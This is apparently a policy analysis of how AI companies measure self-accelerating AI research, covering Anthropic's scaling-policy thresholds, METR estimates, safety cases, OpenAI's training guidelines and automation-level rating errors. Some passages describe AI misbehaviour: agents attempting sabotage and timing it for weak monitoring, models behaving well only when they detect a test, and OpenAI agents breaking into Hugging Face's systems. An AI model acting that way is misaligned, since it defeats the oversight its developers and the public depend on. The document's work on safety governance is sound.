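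Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they still need computing power to test their ideas. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimates that this made AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic was more pessimistic about how much individual gains speed up overall progress. In an informal survey, its staff estimated their own gain from the same model at about 4 times, but the company thought doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

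A simple way to compare these views is to assume that progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to a fixed power. Todd's figures imply a power of about 0.39 and Anthropic's about 0.19.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain in AI progress, Todd's figures | Gain in AI progress, Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
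| 12 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |

The last row uses the average productivity figure that Anthropic staff reported in October for the company's most capable internal model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People tend to overestimate such gains, so the row's value is probably too high. Even if people agreed on the figure, they could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

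### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The first serious dispute over acceleration was about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, by Todd's reading of that index.

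The measured acceleration depended heavily on which model the analyst chose as the start of the new trend. In Anthropic's figures, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored on the old trend. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's public index, but they were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they were not an independent check.

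Todd considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
- AI was learning general skills for long tasks, which would help on many benchmarks at once.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive.

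He found the first two the most plausible. The last fit poorly with the dates, since the researchers who built Mythos Preview had only earlier models to help them. In February they had estimated their gain from Opus 4.6 at about 2 times, which, even if accurate, is too small to explain a tripling of the pace. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after interviewing the people responsible, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check this.

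Mythos Preview therefore gave little reason to declare the threshold crossed. However, it showed that a large jump can happen without much help from AI, and the condition about the cause is meant to exclude such jumps.

### Estimates from August to November

The evidence had grown stronger by August. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

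Anthropic's next published estimates also did not establish a doubling. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the speed-up as 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave it as 1.7 times.

METR's November figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

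The estimate is quite sensitive to choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

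The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on the messier parts of research. Infobae reports that METR added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The error could also go the other way if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

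Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. This seems a reasonable reading but not the only one. The evidence makes some acceleration very likely and a true doubling possible, but the range is far too wide to distinguish a factor of 1.8 from a factor of 2.2.

### Does the measure come too late?

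A company can't measure a trend until several models have followed it. Mythos Preview, for example, put Anthropic about four months ahead of schedule, but four months of steadily doubled progress would produce the same lead. To tell an unusually good model from a lasting change, the company has to wait for the next few models. If the change is real, the company will be training those models at the faster pace.

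Outsiders usually wait longer still, because they see only the models that a company releases.

Anthropic's wording partly answers the objection by allowing the company to act on a doubling it expects, as it did in November. But forecasts of acceleration have been poor. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. A company that relied on such forecasts would have thought it was below the threshold. It seems wiser to let either a measurement or a forecast set off the trigger, so that a worrying measurement counts even when the forecast is low.

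### Can anyone separate the causes?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which removes one of the main alternative explanations. It was much less sure of its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the gain, and it thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

This uncertainty matters because a strict reading of version 3.4 could put the threshold a good deal further away than the headline figure suggests. If AI supplied 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, other factors supplied the remaining 0.18. Without AI, progress would then have run at 1.18 times its old pace, and the actual pace would be only 1.6 times that. On the same assumption, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to be double what it would have been without AI.

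There may be no correct way to divide credit for a result between people and AI. Suppose an engineer has an idea, agents run fifty variations of it overnight, and one works. The agents needed her idea, but on her own she might have tried only five variations and missed the one that worked. Interviews can establish that both contributed, though not in what proportions.

Anthropic reduces this problem by asking only whether a substantial contribution from automation is *plausible*. That is a sensible standard for a safety trigger, since a company that demanded proof could wait for years. But the comparison with a world without AI still requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been in that world. Anthropic could drop the comparison and require only a doubling of the fastest earlier pace and a plausible role for AI. The test would then exclude steady progress without needing that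 estimate.

Secrecy is harder to fix. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended them in the post that ETV Bharat carried, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. The concern is legitimate, but it means that a company will often have the most reason to hide the best evidence about an acceleration threshold. An outside reviewer with full access is therefore more important for this threshold than for one based on a published test.

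### Limiting speed directly

Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not by itself oblige the company to slow down. Anthropic commits to delaying development mainly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or when all competitors that will soon have one can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. In a close race with less careful rivals, neither condition holds, so the trigger would show that progress is too fast without slowing it.

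Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models would directly limit the pace of AI progress. He intends it to give researchers time for safety testing and security work, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

Anthropic's recent schedule illustrates the effect of a 90-day wait after training. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. With the wait, a model finished in mid-July could not have helped build later ones until mid-October, when the company had already finished or nearly finished two more. Each model would help build the model two or three generations later instead of the next one. The loop would continue more slowly, and nobody would have to measure the speed of progress or decide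 what caused it.

A company that adopts such a limit alone loses time to its competitors. When Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A legal limit would slow the other American developers too, though it would not bind their competitors abroad.

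## The case for safety arguments in place of preset levels

Companies set conditions such as an AL4 share, the replacement of a research staff or a doubling of speed before they have seen the systems those conditions will apply to. Some people inside AI companies now doubt that any conditions set in advance will fit those systems. They want the developer to argue for the safety of each system as it stands, using whatever evidence suits that system.

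The most complete form of such an argument is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI companies and covers development as well as deployment. Covering development matters for automated research because the harm could begin before anyone outside the company uses the model.

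Suppose a company wants to let an agent repair and restart training runs overnight. In its safety case, the company might argue that the agent can't do lasting damage before an engineer notices. To support this, it would have to show that the agent can't alter the training data, that a separate system logs everything the agent does, and that engineers can restore the run from a saved copy. The evidence might include a test in which staff tell the agent to tamper with the data and the agent fails to do so. If the company later gives the agent access to the data, part of the argument no longer holds and the company has to revise it, but nobody has to decide whether the work is at AL4 or AL5.

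### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic moved towards this approach in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had found preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high.

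Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, so the ambiguity did not leave its own models unprotected. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, which is harder when a company isn't sure whether it has crossed one.

Anthropic also came to think that fixed lists of controls were too rigid. Its original policy described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left those for ASL-4 and above largely blank for later. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to replacing a programmer but far from replacing a weapons specialist, so a single numbered level would suit one ability but not the other.

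The last reason was the difficulty of providing the safeguards that higher levels would require. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard, SL5, that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, and considers it impossible at present. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also feared that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Even much more modest safeguards can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

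The cost of security is a good reason for a company to hesitate to commit alone, but it doesn't favor safety arguments over preset levels, because a convincing argument that state attackers can't steal a model would require much the same security as a list of controls written to stop them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at greater length. Williams and Freund draw on his account in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, to explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models were still below the higher thresholds, because declaring that a model had reached one could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Duties tied to automation levels would similarly tempt a company to understate its automation. Karnofsky also stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken, and did not expect sufficient regulation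 to arrive soon. He regards the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally as the biggest change in the new version.

### Military advice against levels

American military advisers had rejected levels in another field more than a decade earlier. In July 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. It recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy.

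The task force objected that levels drew attention to the computer, when success depended on how the computer and its operators worked together. Levels also implied that designers could fix a vehicle at one degree of autonomy for a whole mission. In practice, control may pass back and forth. For example, a drone might fly itself to an area, where an operator then directs its camera. The task force wanted designers to ask instead which decisions to delegate to the machine, how that division should change during a mission, and what they would give up with each choice.

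Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Epoch's scale, because it rates each task separately. The criticism applies more to Anthropic's index, which combines thousands of tasks into a few percentages. But the task force was advising on how to design and buy equipment, so its objections are stronger against using levels to describe a system than against using a level to trigger a safety review.

### What replaced the levels

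The current policy, version 3.4, still lists capability thresholds. For each one, it recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but it doesn't specify how. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. It thinks they would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make an argument and whether each argument was adequate. Similarly, in drug regulation, the company chooses how to show that a medicine is safe and the regulator decides whether it has succeeded.

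A developer can add to its safety argument as the danger grows. For AI that might sabotage its developer, Anthropic expects the first arguments to be fairly simple and to rely mostly on what the models can't do. As it becomes harder to argue that the models lack dangerous abilities, a developer would add evidence from monitoring, limits on access, and tests of whether the models tend to deceive people.

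Anthropic's own duties centre on its Risk Reports, in which, unlike in a safety case, the company can conclude that the risk is high. It promises to admit when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk that rival models already pose. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the final decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

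Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, and publicly grades its own progress on them. The goals aren't binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had met two of the first goals by launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal study of how better data retention could improve its safeguards.

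Anthropic had tried the new approach shortly before the rewrite. When it struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, it wrote a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The safety work could go ahead before Anthropic settled whether the model had crossed the threshold. The promise also relied on a threshold, but comparing a new model with an existing one is much easier than comparing it with a job.

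### What still depends on a threshold

Anthropic still has to judge thresholds under its rewritten policy. Some duties depend on dates or comparisons with earlier models, but others depend on the threshold for automated R&D.

| Anthropic's duty | When it applies | Depends on the automated R&D threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | Every three to six months | No |
| Analyse a model between reports | When the company releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks | No |
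| Obtain an external review | When a report covers a model past the threshold and its redactions hide important information | Yes |
| Delay development while in the lead | When the company has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes |
| Match careful competitors, delaying if necessary | When every company with a model past the threshold, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Yes |
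| Try to match a competitor's better safeguard | When there is strong evidence that it is better and the cost is comparable | No |

Most of the duties that could delay a model or force Anthropic to admit outside reviewers still depend on the threshold, whose wording the company has revised twice since February. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review earlier, which helps, but no outsider can require one.

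Companies therefore still have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is weaker than before. The declaration no longer leads directly to a pause, though the company may still have to show sensitive evidence to reviewers who are free to criticise it in public.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter use of safety arguments in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

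The documentation should cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the details. Developers should remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, have models attack the company's own containment to find gaps, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

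OpenAI also has a procedure for challenging the argument. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. If someone finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

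The trigger here is the start or continuation of a training run, so OpenAI doesn't need to estimate how close the model is to replacing a researcher. It does have to decide which runs count as "frontier", but that is easier because a company usually knows which of its models are the most capable.

The proposal still includes some numerical thresholds. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models detect that they are being tested, and to set values at which they would not proceed. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, much of the other evidence would be worthless.

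The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the September plan would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

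### What the critics say

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They worried most about the loss of the commitment to pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning to everyone else, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends deployment would attract much less attention.

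They thought the old promise was worth less than it seemed, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't taking equivalent measures, and they already doubted that the company would really pause. The old policy started with demanding safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others did less, while the new one starts with more modest safeguards that Anthropic strengthens if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

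Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's commitment to make a case about misaligned models at the entry-level threshold. It only recommends a strong argument, and at a higher threshold. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, but they say Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

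On balance, they still preferred an honest account of what Anthropic could do over a promise it would not keep. They welcomed the Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed. They also proposed inexpensive ways to make the policy firmer, such as a minimum level of staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval for models above a certain capability. Their concern that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks might copy the weaker commitments without the additional reporting is harder to address.

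SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, had objected to an earlier step in the same direction. In October 2024 it lowered Anthropic's rating because version 2.0 of the company's framework had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with more qualitative descriptions. For example, the first version had required a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between the models Anthropic tested and the point of danger, and version 2.0 dropped the figure.

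Anthropic's experience supports both sides of this dispute. The company admitted that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so the number had given a false impression of precision. But because the policy contained numbers, Anthropic could also identify shortfalls that a requirement for a "strong" argument would not have revealed. It disclosed that the tests in one field weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late.

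The strongest criticism is that a company judging its own safety argument may be less constrained than it would be by even a vague preset level. Version 2.0 suggests that such arguments can still be binding, because it already relied on them instead of fixed tests but required the company to act if one failed. Version 3.0 still preferred arguments but removed most of the consequences of failure. How firmly a safety argument binds a company therefore depends largely on what the company must do when the argument is unconvincing. OpenAI's vetoes provide one such consequence, but only as long as its senior leaders are willing to use them.

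### When is an argument good enough?

With a safety argument, a company doesn't have to decide whether a task is at AL3 or AL4, but it does have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a company's agents do a million research tasks a year and attempt serious sabotage in one of every 100,000. If the monitors miss 5% of those ten attempts, one gets through every two years on average. If one in fifty of the missed attempts causes lasting harm, the company should expect such harm about once a century.

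Anthropic's policy doesn't give a figure for judging whether once a century is safe enough. The estimate is also sensitive to the monitors' miss rate. If they miss 20% of attempts instead of 5%, the harm comes about once every 25 years. The true miss rate could easily be that high, because an agent that decides to commit sabotage may also choose the moments when monitoring is weakest, and the company might have tested its monitors only on clumsier attempts.

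Disagreement about the 5% is still more useful than disagreement about a label, because a reviewer who doubts the figure can ask for a harder test of the monitors, and the company can improve them. If the reviewer instead thinks that work the company rates AL3 is at AL4, they have found a misclassification but haven't learned what to fix.

However, somebody still has to accept or reject the whole argument. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, but found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Under Anthropic's current policy, a similar verdict from an external reviewer would be public and embarrassing, but the company's leaders could still proceed. Companies have begun to look for shared standards that would give such verdicts more influence. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to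 set global rules* (2026), OpenAI suggests that international standards could define "high-quality evidence". Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

OpenAI has since returned to preset thresholds, alongside arguments. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed industry-wide limits on capability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

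OpenAI would locate the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is far more exact than a judgment about whether AI could replace a researcher, but it measures the danger less directly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code.

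Automation levels could serve the same purpose and be more closely tied to the risk. Many safety arguments for AI research will rely on what people do, such as choosing each step or approving each result. An argument that relies on an engineer choosing each step has to be revised once the work moves from AL3 to AL4. A framework could therefore require a new safety argument whenever an important kind of work moves up a level, without fixing the safeguards in advance. If the raters misjudged the level, the company would review its argument too early or too late, but the mistake alone would not stop a training run.

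## Whether adjacent levels can be told apart

Any rule tied to automation levels, even one that requires only a new safety argument, depends on someone noticing when work has moved up a level. This is easy when the levels are far apart, such as a task on which AI adds nothing and one that an agent does alone overnight. Neighbouring levels are harder to tell apart, and two boundaries matter most to a safety framework. The first is between AL3 and AL4, where an engineer hands over the whole job and an early duty would probably begin. The second is between AL4 and AL5, where the engineer stops supervising the job.

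### One experiment, two ratings

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out whether removing duplicated text from the training data makes a small model better. The agent proposes three ways of detecting duplicates, and she rejects one as too slow. The agent writes the code and trains a dozen small models overnight. The next day she notices that the agent is comparing the models on a test whose answers appear in the training data, and tells it to use another test. The agent repeats the comparison and drafts a report. She rewrites the conclusion and sends the report to her team.

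The engineer's two days fit both Epoch AI's description of AL3, where the human "still makes calls and stitches things together", and its description of AL4, where the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

| What the engineer did | Read as AL3 | Read as AL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the question | Set the first of several pieces of work | Made a high-level request |
| Struck out a method | Made a call about the design | Corrected the plan |
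| Changed the test | Made the decision on which the result depends | Corrected the course |
| Rewrote the conclusion | Put the pieces together into a finding | Approved the output after editing it |

The difficulty is that a course correction is also a call. Two raters could watch the whole experiment and still disagree about its level.

One way to separate the levels is to ask what the agent would have done if the engineer had said nothing. If it would have stopped and waited for her next decision, the work is at AL3; if it would have carried on, the work is at AL4. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has a similar step between a computer that needs approval and one that goes ahead unless the human vetoes its choice. The experiment rates AL4 on this test because the agent would have finished it with the flawed comparison. Work would still be at AL4 if the engineer watched every line and interrupted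 constantly, although that hardly counts as handing over a job. But a company can apply the test using its logs, without asking anyone how closely they felt they were directing the work.

Now suppose the agent repeats the experiment whenever new data arrives and applies the best method itself. The engineer reads a summary once a month and has once told the agent to use a larger model. Epoch's AL5 allows a little human involvement, so this task qualifies. As worded in press accounts of Anthropic's index, such as Raj's, AL5 allows none, so even the monthly reading might exclude the task. The task doesn't fit AL4 well either, because nobody approves the agent's choices before they take effect.

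A company with heavy duties at AL5 would have a reason to prefer the stricter wording, since one human message a month could keep a task below AL5. "No human involvement" also can't be taken quite literally, because people request the system and pay for its chips. Raters have to decide when the task starts and ends. If they start it just after the request and end it just before the approval, almost any AL4 task becomes AL5.

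### Vague words and borderline cases

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases that further facts would not settle. The usual example is a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. It stops being a heap at some stage, but no single grain seems to make the difference.

"Close direction" is vague in the same way. The duplicate-text experiment could have forty versions, with the engineer intervening forty times in the first, thirty-nine times in the second, and so on down to once in the last. The first would clearly be AL3 and the last AL4, but it is hard to believe that one fewer intervention could move a task from one level to the other.

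A rater who overlooked the message about the flawed test can correct the rating after reading it. But more records won't help if the rater has read every message and still can't say whether nine interventions amount to "close direction". In that case the term is too vague, and the company has to decide what it means.

Legislators often draw a line by choosing a number. A speed limit of 50 settles what counts as driving too fast, although 51 is hardly more dangerous. A framework could put a task at AL4 if the person intervenes no more than three times in a day's work. That would produce quick and consistent ratings, but an engineer could get round it by putting ten instructions into one message. It would also treat all interventions alike, even though changing the test rescued the experiment and striking out a slow method only saved time.

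Leaving the words undefined also makes answers hard to compare. In a 2018 survey described in an earlier Epoch AI review of research on predicting automation, 203 people at machine learning conferences estimated what share of human tasks AI would be able to automate within ten years. Their answers ranged from 10% to 100%. Much of that spread must have been real disagreement about the future, but the survey did not define "automatable", so two people with the same expectations could have given very different answers.

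The review also finds that much of the literature fails to distinguish three things called automation: a machine doing a task, making a worker more productive at it, and reducing the skill it requires. For example, a model could let a junior engineer run an experiment that used to require a senior engineer. Epoch's six levels have no obvious place for that change, because a human may still be doing most of the work.

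### Splitting and merging tasks

Raters who agree on what every word means can still get different totals if they divide the work differently. The company could count the experiment as one task, which would add either one AL4 task or none. Or it could divide the experiment into six tasks: choosing the question, planning, writing code, running the training, choosing the test and drawing the conclusion. If the agent leads only the code and the training runs, two of the six tasks, or 33%, are at AL4. Dividing the code into data handling, training and plotting raises that to four of eight, or 50%, even though the agent has done the same work.

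Epoch's rule of splitting tasks that AI would automate in stages is sensible, but it makes the list depend on a forecast. Someone who expects AI to become good at choosing tests next year might treat that as part of a larger task, while someone who expects it to take a decade would list it separately.

Estimates of automation risk depend heavily on whether researchers rate whole occupations or the tasks within them. Epoch AI recounts that Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations in 2013 and put about half of American employment at high risk. Arntz and colleagues looked at tasks and put the figure at 9% across OECD countries. The two studies covered different countries, but other researchers who rated tasks also found far fewer jobs at high risk. Most occupations include something that is hard to automate, and a single rating for the whole job can miss it.

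Weighting tasks by hours removes part of the problem, because splitting three hours of coding into three tasks leaves the total at three hours. It doesn't help when someone merges three hours at AL4 with three at AL2, because no single level fits the combined task. A company using the levels as a trigger would do better to fix its task list in advance and publish any changes. When it revised the list, it could rate one month's work under both versions to show how much of any change in the results came from the revision.

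### The task that an average hides

Even an accurate average can mislead because, as Chan and colleagues warned, it may barely move when AI takes over the last human activity that holds research back. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has made a similar argument about coding, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his model. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed coding and other work in the same proportions, instant coding would only double output. Halving the time for the other work would then double it again.

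An average can also hide danger. Two laboratories might each have 26% of their work at AL4, but agents in one might mostly draw charts and tidy code, while agents in the other might choose the data that trains the next model, where a hidden change could do lasting damage.

A framework could name the tasks that matter most instead of averaging across all tasks. It might list changes to training data, changes to the monitoring software, launches of large training runs and judgments about safety tests, and impose a duty when any one of them reaches AL4. Raters could then examine each kind of task closely, because there would be perhaps a dozen instead of several hundred. The company would still have to argue about what belongs on the list, and new dangers might appear in unlisted tasks.

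### How rating errors add up

Suppose a company does 1,000 tasks, of which 150 are truly at AL4. Its raters recognise 90% of these, or 135. They also wrongly rate 15% of the other 850 as AL4, which adds about 128. The company therefore reports about 263 tasks at AL4, or 26% of the total, when the true share is 15%. Nearly half of those 263 tasks belong at lower levels.

The result looks surprising because the raters are right most of the time. But there are more than five times as many tasks below AL4 as at it, so a small rate of wrong promotion produces a large number of mistakes. If *t* is the true share, *c* the fraction of AL4 tasks that raters catch and *w* the fraction of other tasks that they wrongly promote, the measured share is

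*m* = *tc* + (1 − *t*)*w*.

Rearranging gives *t* = (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*), so a company that knew its error rates could correct its figure. The table shows this correction for a measured share of 26%, assuming raters catch 90% of the AL4 tasks.

| Other tasks wrongly promoted | True AL4 share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 9% |

A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error. In a random sample of 15,000 tasks, roughly the number press accounts give for Anthropic's index, chance alone would move a 26% share by only about 0.7 points either way, compared with 11 points for the errors in the example.

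The example deliberately matches Anthropic's August figure, but its error rates are invented, and the company's February figure limits how far they could apply. If raters had wrongly rated 15% of lower-level tasks as AL4 in February, they would have reported an AL4 share of at least 15%. Anthropic reported less than 1%. If its raters used the same standard in both months, they must have wrongly rated very few tasks as AL4 in February.

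Raters could still have made many more mistakes in August, because mistakes are most likely near the boundary between levels and far more of the work may have been there by then. Suppose raters wrongly promote half of all borderline AL3 tasks to AL4 and make no other wrong promotions. These mistakes would have added 0.5 points to the index in February if 1% of tasks were borderline, and 12.5 points in August if 25% were. The August figure would then be much too high, but the work would still have moved a long way towards AL4. The direction of the rise is therefore much more certain than its size, which makes it hard to tell whether a trigger set at a particular share has been reached.

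A basic check would be to have two raters judge the same tasks separately, but there seems to be no published figure for how often raters agree on Epoch's scale. According to the earlier Epoch AI review, human raters and GPT-4 showed high agreement on whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast, which is a narrower question than who leads. The review also found "remarkably little agreement" between different methods of measuring how easily AI could automate an occupation, so raters who agree with one another may still be using a measure that others would reject.

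Any agreement figure would also need to be corrected for chance. Two raters who each put 26% of tasks at AL4 at random would agree 62% of the time on whether a task was at that level. Raters who used AL4 at the same rate and agreed on 80% of tasks would score about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two copies of the same model might score close to 1 and still make the same mistake, so at least one of the raters should be a person or a different developer's model.

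Some rating errors also benefit the company. A company that wants to look far ahead of its rivals may rate too many tasks AL4. In November, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic was preparing what could become the largest initial public offering ever. There is no evidence that this influenced the index, but investors may well read such figures. If AL4 carried expensive duties, companies would instead be tempted to rate too few tasks AL4. Suppose the true AL4 share were 35%, and cautious raters identified only 60% of the AL4 tasks while wrongly rating 3% of the other tasks AL4. The company would report 23%, which would not meet a 25% trigger.

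### Ability, permission and the nominal approver

Better raters cannot help if a company can choose its own level. A task stays at AL4 as long as someone has to approve the result, so a company could keep it there by retaining an approver who never really examines the work. This arrangement could last a long time, because OpenAI wants even its automated AI researcher to "work under human supervision".

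California has faced the same problem with cars, in telling SAE Level 2, where the driver must watch the road, from Level 3, where the system does the whole driving task. When Tesla began testing its Full Self-Driving software with customers on city streets in 2020, California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles applied from Level 3 upwards. A company testing at those levels needed a permit and had to report collisions and how often its drivers took over from the system.

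In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that year, Tesla classified the city-street software as Level 2. The cars could follow a route and turn at junctions, but Tesla said drivers had to supervise constantly because the system couldn't recognise and respond to everything on the road. Tesla expected the finished version to stay at Level 2. The department at first accepted that its testing rules did not apply. In January 2022, after software updates and videos of dangerous use, it told Tesla that it was reconsidering.

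Tesla had a reasonable case under SAE's standard, which bases a level on the role the designers give the driver. A car that can drive itself for an hour is still at Level 2 if the driver is supposed to watch the whole time. Critics replied that Tesla really intended a higher level, because its chief executive was publicly promising cars that would drive themselves. Both arguments depend on design intent, and the company knows its own intent far better than the regulator does.

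An AI company could use the same defence more easily. Tesla's drivers had to sit in the car, so they had a strong reason to watch the road for their own safety. An engineer who approves an experiment without reading it is in no danger, and the damage may not show until a later model misbehaves.

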